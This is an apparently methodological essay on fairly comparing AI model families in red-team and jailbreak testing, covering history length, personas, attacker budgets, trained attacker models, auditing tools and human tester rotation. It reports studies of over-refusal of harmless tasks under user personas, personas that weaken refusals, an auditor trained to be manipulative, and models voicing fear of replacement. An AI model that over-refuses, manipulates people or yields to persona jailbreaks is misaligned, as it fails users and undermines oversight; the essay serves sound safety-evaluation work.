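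Replay also affects what the safer models' scores mean. Claude repeatedly apologised to Lee for having encouraged his beliefs, although GPT-5.0 Instant had written the encouragement. This shows that Claude can recover from a bad conversation, but not how often it would have got into one. Nicholls and colleagues accept this limit and point out that the same situation can occur in real use, because a company may replace the model behind its chatbot while a user's conversation continues.

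### Is it the content or the length?

In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, the longer histories also contained more extreme material, so the scores can't show which of the two mattered. Testers can separate them by adding a condition with *neutral filler*, a harmless conversation with the same number of turns and tokens as the loaded one. Here are invented failure rates for two families:

| History before the test message | Family R | Family S |
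|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 50 turns of neutral filler | 8% | 20% |
| 50 loaded turns of the same length | 27% | 27% |

R and S look identical without the middle row, which shows that length alone adds 3 points for R and 15 for S. The loaded content adds another 19 for R and 7 for S. S has a general problem with long conversations, which would also affect users who never raise a dangerous subject.

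Every family needs its own filler condition, because extra text made some models refuse more and others less in the experiment with padded agents. Filler isn't completely neutral, because 50 cheerful, helpful replies may make another helpful reply more likely. Using two unrelated fillers, such as cooking and spreadsheets, gives some idea of how much the choice of filler matters. If the test message only makes sense after the loaded turns, testers can keep those turns next to it and put the filler before them.

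Removing content from a long text is harder than adding filler. Geng and colleagues had models read political books and articles, then checked whether their answers to survey questions had changed. Longer reading generally produced more change with conservative texts, while answers tended to change early or not at all with progressive ones. The researchers then blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the intact conservative texts and still changed 83% to 90% after reading the redacted versions.

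They conclude that the broader framing drives the change more than specific information does. That is plausible, but the texts were up to 80,000 words long. Removing 200 sentences of 20 words each would cut only 4,000 words, and the remaining text still had the same political slant. The experiment therefore shows that the most relevant sentences weren't essential, but it doesn't show what effect an equally long neutral text would have had.

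Another way to hold length constant is to pair each test conversation with a *matched control* that follows the same plan without the content under study. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 30 invented users based on real cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. A simulated user held two live 16-turn conversations for each plan. Both had the same opening turns, so they began in the same tone, and distress increased on the same schedule in both, but only one included a delusion.

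The effect of the delusion depended heavily on the model. In the last four turns, the user spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, pointed the user to outside help in 37.2% of its replies to these turns when there was no delusion and 8.3% when there was. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often when there was a delusion. All the conversations were equally long, so length can't explain either result. How quickly the distress increased made no detectable difference to the average.

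Even the weaker models usually detected the distress. When the researchers asked them to rate it before replying, these models rated it at least moderate in 88% or more of those last turns, with or without a delusion.

Matched live conversations diverge once the target starts replying. If a model accepts the delusion at turn 5, the simulated user responds to that, and by turn 13 the histories differ in more than the delusion. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the delusion and everything it led to. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a related experiment on safety prompts and suggest replaying frozen histories as a solution. Testers could do the same here by saving both conversations just before the last message and giving them to every target.

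### Patterns that don't need a history

Sometimes a conversation history strengthens a behaviour that was already there. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about themselves, sometimes treating them as therapy clients and sometimes as ordinary interviewees. The models often described their training in terms of punishment, shame or fear of being replaced. To test whether the models were building up a story as they went along, the researchers ran 200 sessions, keeping earlier answers in the history for half of them and asking every question in a fresh chat for the rest.

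The first answers averaged 2.33 such themes in both halves. The match is unsurprising because no session has a history at the first question, but the themes' presence in those answers shows that they could appear without one. After that, the average rose by 0.044 themes per question with a history and fell by 0.037 without. These trends add up to a gap of about 0.7 themes by the tenth question. Over whole sessions, the difference was small, and the data are compatible with no difference.

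After an abrupt change of subject, ChatGPT and Grok returned to these themes much more strongly if they had a conversation history, while Gemini returned to them about equally often with or without one. A test that used only long sessions would have shown all three describing themselves in this way, and readers might have mistakenly attributed Gemini's behavior to the earlier conversation.

Adding a fresh-chat condition to a red-team campaign takes little extra work. Testers send each target the session's final request on its own, reworded where necessary so that it makes sense without the earlier turns. If two families differ by 15 points on these isolated requests and by 18 points after 40 turns, most of the gap exists even without the earlier conversation.

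## How do personas affect results, and how can they be controlled?

Two target models can receive the same request after the same number of turns and still be tested under different conditions, because whether a model refuses also depends on who seems to be asking and what persona the model adopts.

A question about drug doses means something different when the user persona is a nurse than when it is someone who has just described feeling hopeless. A target assigned the persona of a villain may treat a harmful reply as staying in character. The target also has a *default character*, which is how it behaves when nobody gives it a role, usually as the polite assistant its developer trained. Testers can't make the default character the same for every family, and they shouldn't try, because it is a large part of what they are comparing.

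In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed the internal activity of two small open models towards a compliant character. Refusals fell sharply, apparently because the models still formed a refusal but no longer expressed it, which suggests how a persona can remove a refusal.

A persona can also increase refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), assigning the role of a safety monitor raised refusals of attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Treating "with a persona" as a single, more dangerous condition would therefore be a mistake.

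A model's default character can shift without any instruction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how assistant-like a model's internal activity remained while other AI models played ordinary users. With GPT-5 as the user, the open model Qwen 3 32B stayed close to its usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy, even though the simulated user was not attacking it. Testers therefore need a separate baseline without a persona for each subject.

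### What an ordinary biography can do

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested the effect of user personas by giving AI agents 176 tasks in harmful and harmless versions. Each task came with no user biography, a short biography, or the same biography plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. The biography described a project coordinator who liked reading, films and travel.

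On harmful tasks, the plain biography generally made agents refuse more and complete less. The disclosure often pushed results further in the same direction, but the effects were modest and some didn't survive correction for multiple comparisons. The harmless tasks show the cost of this caution. The scores below measure how fully the agents completed them:

| Model | No biography | Plain biography | Biography and disclosure |
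|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

GPT-5 mini stayed near 75% in all three conditions, so the effect differed even between two models from one developer.

The middle column matters most for test design. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 14.9 points between the first condition and the last, but it lost 8.8 of them when the user mentioned only a job and some hobbies. Without the plain biography, Yildirim would have attributed the whole drop to the disclosure. To measure a particular persona's effect, testers therefore need two baselines, one with no persona and one with a plain persona of similar length. Yildirim used only one plain biography, so it's unclear whether a different job and hobbies would have had the same effect.

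### Assigned personas fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how long an assigned persona lasts. They used seven models from four families: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models each played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*, and were also tested without a persona.

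Every dialogue had just over 100 rounds and used scripted user messages. In half of them, an interviewer asked the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user sent everyday questions and requests that real people had put to chatbots, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The messages were used in two random orders, which brought the total to 36 dialogues per model.

The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation, and added a test question after each cut. The safety test had 450 questions, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. Each question followed a fresh copy of the history, so one answer couldn't influence the next. The persona instructions stayed in place throughout, and even the longest dialogue fitted comfortably within the amount of text its model could read.

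With no conversation history, models playing a character refused fewer harmful questions and more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the history grew, they refused more harmful questions, eventually matching or exceeding the no-persona level. The characters also became less distinct, with 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing persona replies from ordinary ones by the end of the dialogues.

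Fading personas can't fully explain why the models became safer. The personas faded faster in the everyday dialogues, where the decline was clear by round 7, than in the interviews, where it became clear only near the end. If fading were the only cause, refusals of harmful questions should have recovered faster in the everyday dialogues. But as the dialogues got longer, models refused more of these questions after interviews. The topic of the conversation history probably affected refusals too.

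The scoring may also exaggerate the initial danger. The judge counted only explicit refusals, so an evasive answer in character counted as compliance. When a user asked Michael Scott how to "snipe" a politician, one model talked about exposing the politician's failings, which wouldn't help an assassin. Other replies were more worrying. Lestat began to answer a question about hurting someone when there was no conversation history, but refused outright after 102 rounds. So part of the early gap is probably real, and part may reflect a change in how the models declined.

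Either way, testers have to vary length and persona together. Here are invented failure rates for one target:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5% | 15% |
| Assigned persona | 25% | 15% |

Testers need all four cells to see that the target weakens as conversations get longer while the persona's effect fades. If they ran only the persona sessions, they would conclude that long conversations make this target safer. Running only 40-turn sessions would lead them to conclude that the persona has no effect.

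Families may also lose their personas at different speeds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models kept them better, but Gemini was the only model in the largest size group, so its result could reflect its family rather than its size. If one family loses its persona by turn 10 and another keeps it until turn 40, a 40-turn test puts them under different conditions for most of the session. How long each family keeps its persona is a real difference between the models rather than a confound.

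An attacker can slow the fading by reminding the target of its role. The everyday messages in this experiment contained no such reminders. Testers should therefore decide in advance when reminders occur. If attackers add them whenever a target seems to slip, the families that resist the role most will get the most reminders.

### Evidence that the model matters more

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier research may have overestimated the effects of personas. They tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion or disability. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, or how offensive it was. Each prompt used one of nine wordings. Because testing every combination would have cost too much, the researchers drew ten random combinations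 of persona and wording for each text, for a total of about 127,000 prompts per model.

All three tasks were harmless, so every refusal was unnecessary. The experiment therefore measures overcaution and can't show whether a persona makes a model more likely to help with something dangerous.

The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of prompts and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Across all models, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for logic.

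This ranking of causes is sound as an average, but it can mislead anyone comparing particular models. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, the importance of a factor $X$ is proportional to

$$\sum_x \Pr(X=x)\,\bigl|\Pr(\text{refusal} \mid X=x) - \Pr(\text{refusal})\bigr|$$

which is the average distance between the refusal rate at each level of the factor and the overall rate. The calculation pools all the models, so a factor that matters enormously for two of them and hardly at all for the other 14 gets a low score.

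Prompt wording ranked last among the factors, but for some models it largely determined whether they refused. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of offensiveness prompts overall and 52.0% of those that left the form of the answer open. These open prompts made up about a third of the total, so they account for virtually all of its refusals (a third of 52.0% is 17.3%). The same calculation for Gemma 2 9B gives 13.2%, which also matches its overall rate.

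Persona effects were just as uneven across models. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised the refusal rate from about zero to 17.3% for Qwen1.5-32B and to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B, while six other models almost never refused with or without one. The measured importance of the model also depends on which models the researchers included, and it would shrink considerably without Llama 2, which refused far more than the rest.

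The measurement also has problems. Some prompts asked how, for example, a Black person would classify a pair of sentences, and a model might reasonably object that the question invites stereotyping. The researchers detected refusals by matching opening phrases, including "No" followed by a comma, but that can also be a genuine answer to a question that begins "Would a ...". They didn't check the labels by hand.

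The experiment is still good evidence that testers should rule out the model, the task and the wording before attributing a refusal to a persona. It doesn't conflict with *Persistent Personas?*, which measured a different outcome. Neither study gives a reason to expect a persona to affect every model family equally.

### One persona treatment, three families

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, published figures that show how far a persona can move a comparison. They wanted training data for hate-speech detectors, so they asked several models to write about 34 identity groups, either directly or in the voice of a character. For three models from different families, they report these refusal rates:

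| Model | Direct request | With persona | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% | 20.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% | 12.3 |

Write $r_f(p)$ for family $f$'s rate of non-refusal with persona $p$, and $r_f(\varnothing)$ for its rate with none. The persona effect is $\Delta_f(p) = r_f(p) - r_f(\varnothing)$, and the gap between families A and B splits into two parts:

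$$r_A(p) - r_B(p) = \bigl[r_A(\varnothing) - r_B(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[\Delta_A(p) - \Delta_B(p)\bigr]$$

For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, this gives

$$58.2 = 3.8 + 54.4$$

The two models are 3.8 points apart on direct requests and 58.2 points apart with the persona. Almost all of the larger gap exists because the persona affects one model much more than the other. Giving every model the same persona prevents an unfair comparison, but it doesn't make the result apply to other personas.

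These figures show how the arithmetic works, but they are less reliable as a description of the companies' products. All three models are old, and Claude 3 Haiku comes from an earlier generation than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers detected refusals by keyword, which misses refusals where the model declines politely or changes the subject. The persona also came with a fictional framing that the direct requests lacked, so the drop measures the combined effect of both.

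The persona condition may also have contained easier requests. Zhang and colleagues describe 3,400 prompts per condition, but the three persona rates match, to the decimal, those from their main run of 155,380 prompts per model. Half the prompts in that run asked for favourable views of a group. If the persona rates come from that run, some of the drop is due to these easier requests rather than to personas.

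A reply can be harmless even if it isn't a refusal. In the main run, a panel of six automated judges labelled only 3.6% to 4.3% of these three models' usable replies as hate speech. The share was higher in a separate breakdown for GPT-4o-mini, reaching 21.3% for characters based on hateful posts. A comparison based on hateful output could therefore show much smaller gaps between models than one based on refusals.

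### Changing the persona and nothing else

To isolate a persona's effect, testers have to keep the request identical. Yildirim placed the biography before an unchanged task. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) kept the user's side of whole conversations identical. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to three models in a default, a sarcastic and a cold style, so differences between the styles can't come from what the user said. However, DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the scripts and was one of the three models tested, which is a flaw for comparing families.

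Identical requests can sound odd coming from different personas. A teenager and a chemist wouldn't phrase a question about solvents in the same way, and wording that doesn't fit the persona may make the target model more cautious. Testers can choose neutral phrasing that suits every persona, or run a second version of the test in which each persona uses its own vocabulary. The second version is more realistic, but it can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of its phrasing.

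If a test combines a persona with another device, such as a fictional setting, testers need four conditions to separate their effects: neither, the persona alone, the fiction alone, and both. *PersonaHate* has only the first and last, so it is unclear how much of any effect comes from the persona. The same is true of Cisco's role-play attacks.

Testers should also write three or four paraphrases of each persona's description to see how much of the difference between personas comes from wording. In the safety monitor experiment, a long description raised refusals by 17.7 points and a minimal one by 8.9, although the role was the same. If each persona has a single description, "the nurse" may do worse than "the teacher" only because the nurse's description is longer.

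Testers also need to put the persona in the same place for every model. Hu and colleagues found that results depended on whether they put it in the system prompt or the user's message, more so for Llama than for some other models. If one family's product doesn't let outsiders set a system prompt, testers should put the persona in the user's message for all families.

### Checking that the persona held

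A session labelled "nurse" says little about nurses if the attacker has stopped sounding like one by turn 15. AI models that play users can drift just as targets do. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating conversations, includes a check for this. Before the conversation and again at set turns, the researchers ask the simulated user the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the distance from the original answer:

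$$d_t = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot e_0}{\lVert e_t \rVert\,\lVert e_0 \rVert}$$

Here $e_0$ represents the answer before the conversation and $e_t$ the answer at turn $t$. A distance near zero means the persona has barely changed. In a red-team campaign, testers should ask these questions in a copy of the session so they don't become part of the history.

When a model is assigned a persona, a judge can rate how well each reply fits the character, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did on a five-point scale. This rating should be separate from the safety rating. Otherwise, the judge may mistake a refusal given in character for compliance, or a return to the assistant's usual voice for a refusal.

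Testers should keep the sessions in which the persona failed. The target's behaviour affects whether the persona holds, so dropping these sessions would bias the comparison in the same way as adjusting for the observed number of turns. Medical researchers address this problem with *intention to treat* analysis, in which they group patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if they stopped taking it. Testers can likewise count every session under its planned persona and report separately how often the persona held.

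The same rule applies to targets that refuse to take on a role. Reani and colleagues tested a harmful persona separately from their other styles, partly to keep harmful output out of their main data. But in a safety ranking, refusing a dangerous role is a successful defence. If testers removed those sessions, a family that blocks 90% of harmful personas would be scored only on the 10% it failed to block.

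### Why one persona can't rank the families

Suppose testers try four user personas on two families, with the same requests and the same lengths:

| User persona | Family V fails | Family W fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Nurse | 22% | 10% |
| Novelist | 12% | 26% |
| Worried parent | 9% | 15% |
| Security researcher | 25% | 13% |
| Average of the four personas | 17% | 16% |

Testing with only the nurse persona would suggest that V is more than twice as easy to break as W, and testing with only the novelist would suggest the reverse. Each result would be correct, but only for the persona used. Averaging across personas shows almost no difference between V and W, which hides the most useful finding, that V is more vulnerable to claims of professional need and W to storytelling.

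A claim about users in general needs several personas drawn from a stated population, such as the customers of a particular product. To get a varied dataset, Zhang and colleagues chose 2,285 personas from a pool of 457,000 by repeatedly adding the one least like those they already had. This method is good for finding weaknesses because it reaches rare characters that a random sample would probably miss. But it gives unusual characters more weight than they have in the pool, so it is poor for estimating an average failure rate. A random sample suits that purpose better because it keeps the pool's proportions. Testers can use both methods if they report the results separately.

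Every family should face the same sampled personas, in the same wordings and at the same session lengths. Testers should choose the personas before they see any results, since a persona that worked well against one family in a pilot is likely to make that family look weak. The number of personas limits how far the results apply to other personas, and running more sessions with the same few doesn't remove that limit. Testers who can test only one persona can still publish a useful result if the headline names it, as in "V fails more often than W when the user claims to be a nurse".

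## How can every model be put under equal pressure by the attacker?

Even when two targets face the same persona, turn limit and opening message, the attacks can differ because an attacker with identical instructions adapts to each target's replies. Human attackers also improve with practice and get tired.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to break language models. The researchers trained an early version against nine models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, because the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Testers therefore have to decide whether to send every model the same messages or put the same effort into attacking each one.

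### Identical messages or equal effort

With *identical messages*, every target receives the same script in the same order. Others can repeat the test, and no target faces a more skilful attacker than another. The main weakness is that some families may have been trained on those messages or very similar ones, which would give them an advantage that may not extend to new attacks.

An old set of attacks can miss a model's weaknesses, and it can't rank new models if they all resist it. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted every human-written attack in a set from a 2025 prompt injection contest; the one apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red could still break it in the same kind of scenario, though in fewer than 4% of attempts.

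With *equal effort*, the attacker gets the same budget for each target and can adapt the attack to it. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on the attacker's skill with each family. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had an 84% success rate on that model with one attempt per goal. An attacker trained against a Qwen model had a 43% success rate on the same gpt-oss-20b target.

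Sending identical messages is often enough to compare two versions of one model, when a developer mainly wants to know whether an update has weakened it. A buyer worried about determined attackers needs the equal-effort rate. Public rankings of model families should report both results, because developers train against different attacks.

Suppose family A fails on 2% of goals when every model gets identical messages and 30% when the attacker puts equal effort into each model, while family B fails on 10% and 15%. A may have learned to recognise familiar attacks without becoming much more robust, or the attacker may be unusually good against A. Repeating the equal-effort test with an unrelated attacker would help distinguish these explanations. The identical messages should be new and private, and testers shouldn't select them for having worked on one family, which would be unfair for the same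 reason as using transcripts harvested from one family's failures.

### Setting the budget

A budget should limit turns, retries, restarts, tokens and, for human testers, hours. A *retry* replaces the last message with a new one and removes the failed exchange from the history. A *restart* abandons the session and begins again with the same goal. With up to $T$ turns per session, $r$ retries per turn and $s$ restarts, the target may have to produce as many as

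$$T(1+r)(1+s)$$

replies for one goal. Ten turns, three retries and two restarts allow 120 replies. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that changing such budgets, or the judge, substantially changed how attacks ranked against one another.

An AI attacker usually rereads the whole history before each message, so it reads more tokens when the model's replies are longer. In the earlier example, user messages were 50 tokens long, and families G and H replied in 150 and 800 tokens. Over ten turns, the attacker would read 9,000 tokens of history with G and 38,250 with H. A limit on all tokens the attacker reads and writes would therefore cut off attacks on H sooner. Testers can avoid this by limiting only what the attacker writes, including any private reasoning.

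The budget should specify whether the attacker can practise and learn between attempts, as well as how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker model GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. But GPT-Red could try out attacks on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, and did much better when it could practise. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker learning from each reply succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent attempts.

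The limits should apply to each goal separately. In one of OpenAI's exercises, GPT-Red worked through ten tasks, carrying over lessons and choosing which to attack next. Real attackers do this, but in a comparison it could leave one family with hardly any attempts on the hardest goals. Testers can clear the attacker's memory after each goal. If they want it to learn from one goal to the next, they can instead clear its memory before each family and give it the same goals in the same order every time.

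Families don't have to use up equal amounts of the budget, because the stopping rules discussed earlier may end some sessions sooner than others.

### Attackers with ties to a tested family

GPT-Red is closely tied to one model family. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and trained it against its own earlier models, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

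If someone used GPT-Red to compare GPT with Claude, the older GPT models would probably look weak because GPT-Red was trained by attacking them. GPT-5.6 would probably look strong because it was trained against GPT-Red. The 0.05% success rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, is good evidence that this training worked against GPT-Red, but it doesn't show whether Sol is harder to break than Claude. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to make that comparison because OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

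An ordinary model may also have an advantage against its own family, perhaps because both respond to similar phrasing. It might instead have a disadvantage, if it shares the target's blind spots. Testers can check by using an attacker from each family against both. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Target from A | Target from B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from A | 30% | 24% |
| Attacker from B | 22% | 36% |
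| Average | 26% | 30% |

With only the first attacker, A looks weaker by 6 points. With only the second, B looks weaker by 14. Write $y_{ij}$ for the success rate of an attacker from family $i$ against a target from family $j$. The advantage of attacking one's own family is then

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(y_{AA} + y_{BB}) - (y_{AB} + y_{BA})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[66 - 46\bigr] = 10 \text{ points}$$

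Each average includes one attack from within the family, so the advantage adds 5 points to both and cancels out of the 4-point gap between them. It cancels only if it is about the same size for both families, and we can't tell from the four rates whether it is.

Anthropic's Petri, which is open-source software rather than a trained attacker, uses a similar design. Any model can play an "auditor" that talks to the target in simulated scenarios, and a separate model then scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception and helping with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports running every target on 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for 362 conversations per target.

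Two auditors are better than one, but the targets also included Gemini and Grok models, which had no auditor from their own family. If the 10-point advantage in the example applied here, it would add 5 points to the averages for Claude and GPT and leave those for Gemini and Grok unchanged. A balanced comparison needs an attacker from every tested family or from none. Testers should also publish the results for each attacker separately.

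In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so testers can change one without changing the other. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends standard Petri for broad comparisons of models and an add-on, Dish, for testing coding agents in the software they normally run in. A neutral owner makes the tool more credible, but testers still have to choose the auditor.

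An attacker's training also affects the kind of pressure it applies. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor with several kinds of reward. When they rewarded it only for identifying a hidden behaviour, it became aggressive and manipulative. When they rewarded alarming findings, it pressed targets to confess. When a judge compared pairs of investigations and some targets had no hidden behaviour, the auditor learned to run systematic experiments. Training against several model families made its strategies more varied. A report should therefore name the attacker model and describe how it was trained, and testers should use the same version throughout the campaign.

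### When an AI attacker stops attacking

Many chat models make poor attackers because their developers trained them not to write harmful material. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Most of the instruction-tuned models tried in *ATTCK-R* (2026) also refused. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright, which broke the required format and halted the session. At other times it wrote correctly formatted messages with no real attack in them, producing long conversations that tested nothing. These failures are harder to catch because the transcript looks complete and the judge correctly marks every reply safe.

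Suppose families A and B both fail in 30% of sessions that contain a genuine attack. If the attacker makes no real attempt in 5% of A's sessions and 40% of B's, the measured rates are

$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 30\% = 28.5\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.60 \times 30\% = 18\%$$

and B looks considerably safer. Dropping the empty sessions would fix this example, but only because the attacker's failures have nothing to do with how hard each goal is. In practice, an attacker may well give up most often on the hardest goals. It is better to have the attacker rewrite a refused message without using up a turn, within a fixed number of tries. If that fails, testers should repair or replace the attacker and rerun the sessions for every family.

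The three refusals in *ADVERSA* mentioned earlier came from an attacker fine-tuned to avoid refusing, and only in conversations with Gemini. One suggested explanation is that the wording of Gemini's refusals triggered what remained of the attacker's own safety training. If so, a target's style can affect how hard the attacker presses. The refusals probably did less damage than one would expect from the figure of 3 in 10 attack turns. Going by the average number of rounds per conversation, there were 41 rounds against Gemini, and the refusals took up about 7% of them.

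Attackers can also drift from their goal. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, the *ADVERSA* attacker began copying the target's helpful tone after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights and no longer asking for anything harmful. The paper attributes this drift to the attacker's training on single-message attacks and to the friendly text building up in the conversation history. If that is right, model families that give long, warm replies will distract the attacker sooner and look safer in long sessions.

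For the main experiment, *ADVERSA* cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to compliment or imitate the target. The attacker had drifted only in conversations of more than about 15 turns, so the shorter runs can't show whether the instruction prevents drift. Before a 40-turn test, testers need to try the attacker at full length against every model family.

Petri has two features that could help. According to Meridian Labs, version 3 can tell the auditor the current turn and how many remain, although this is off by default. Petri can also have another model review the auditor's messages before they reach the target and request a rewrite of any that seem unrealistic. Testers could use a similar reviewer to catch messages in which the auditor has abandoned the goal. The reminders and review rules must be the same for every model family.

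### Rotating human testers

Human testers differ in skill. Li and colleagues used experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three advanced models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes to attempt a goal. If the first tester had only partial success, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The rules were the same for every target, but a target that gave partial answers could face more testers than one that refused completely. Testers comparing model families should decide in advance how many people will attempt each goal.

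A time limit that suits one tester can be too short for another. Li and colleagues' testers lacked specialist knowledge of biology and struggled to succeed on biology questions in 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit on individual attempts and ended that experiment after a total of 240 hours.

Human and automated attacks may also produce different rankings of the targets. Li and colleagues' human testers broke a defence called Cygnet on 70.4% of goals and another, RR, on 51.7%, although Cygnet had looked stronger against automated attacks. Cygnet's automated results came from its developers' own tests, so the reversal is only suggestive, but it is still a good reason to report human and automated results separately.

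A rotation stops differences in skill, learning and fatigue from favouring one family. Three testers attack three families in different orders, using three sets of goals so that nobody attacks the same goal twice:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | A, goal set 1: 14% | B, goal set 2: 18% | C, goal set 3: 16% |
| Tester 2 | B, goal set 3: 20% | C, goal set 1: 24% | A, goal set 2: 22% |
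| Tester 3 | C, goal set 2: 26% | A, goal set 3: 30% | B, goal set 1: 28% |

In this example, the success rates are invented and the three families are equally easy to break. Tester 1 scores 6 percentage points below Tester 2, and Tester 3 scores 6 points above Tester 2. Every tester gains 4 points in round 2 through practice, then loses 2 of them in round 3 through fatigue. Each family still averages 22% because the testers switch families each round. If each tester had stayed with one family for all three rounds, Tester 1's family would have averaged 16% and Tester 3's 28%.

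The rotation doesn't balance what testers learn from one family and use on the next, because anyone who moves on to B has just tested A. Adding three testers with the orders A–C–B, B–A–C and C–B–A corrects this. No rotation can offset skill that applies to only one family, such as years of experience with Claude, so testers should record their experience with each family beforehand. A practice session on a model outside the comparison can reduce learning during the test, and breaks and a daily limit on hours can reduce fatigue.

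Hiding the models' names, as Gray Swan does in its contests, helps keep reputations from influencing testers, but an experienced tester may still recognise a family from its formatting or the way it refuses. Rewriting the replies to disguise their style would change what is being tested. Some models will also give their name if asked, so testers should agree not to ask. After each session, they should guess which family they tested. With three families, random guesses would be right about a third of the time, so if testers are right 80% of the time, the evaluators should report that the blinding largely failed.

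### Checking the pressure that each target received

A common budget sets how much pressure the attacker may apply. The transcripts and logs show how much it actually applied:

| Check | What to record for each family | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal adherence | Share of attacker messages that still pursue the goal, by turn | The share drops earlier with one family |
| Explicitness | Score for each attacker message, from 0 (harmless) to 3 (openly requests the goal) | Many sessions never get beyond hints |
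| Budget spent | Turns, retries, restarts, tokens, hours and attacker refusals per goal | Failed attempts leave much of the budget unused |

Whoever scores the first two checks should see the goal and the attacker's messages but not the target's replies. Otherwise, a request may seem more explicit because the target answered it. Scores should be broken down by turn, since an average can hide an attacker that starts with a direct request and then spends 30 turns chatting.

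Families can differ on these checks even when the test is fair, because a skilled attacker may be blunt with a target that responds to direct requests and subtle with one that doesn't. Testers shouldn't adjust the success rates for explicitness, just as they shouldn't for the observed number of turns. They need to read a sample of transcripts to find out whether a difference reflects the attacker's tactics or a fault in the test.

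Software errors can accidentally give one model family fewer real attacks than the others. Meridian Labs' release notes for Petri describe a fix for simulated tool results that lacked a name Gemini requires, and another for a tool format that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok rejected. Petri now warns testers when a session ends without a successful reply from the target.

Before the campaign, testers should decide what will trigger a rerun, such as the attacker abandoning the goal in more than 5% of its messages to any family. If that happens, they should rerun the affected goals for every family, because rerunning only the family that looked too safe would give the attacker extra chances against it.

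## What must match in the tested systems and in the judging?

Even when the attacker applies equal pressure, two model families' scores aren't comparable if only one family ran with its developer's safety instructions, or if the judge misreads one family's replies more often. Instructions alone can change how models rank. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested its models first through its API without a system prompt, then with the system prompt of its claude.ai app. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of single harmful requests handled safely and the share of child-safety conversations in which the model behaved well throughout.

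| Model | Single requests, API | Single requests, claude.ai | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 84% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 88% | 98% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 86% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 88% | 96% |

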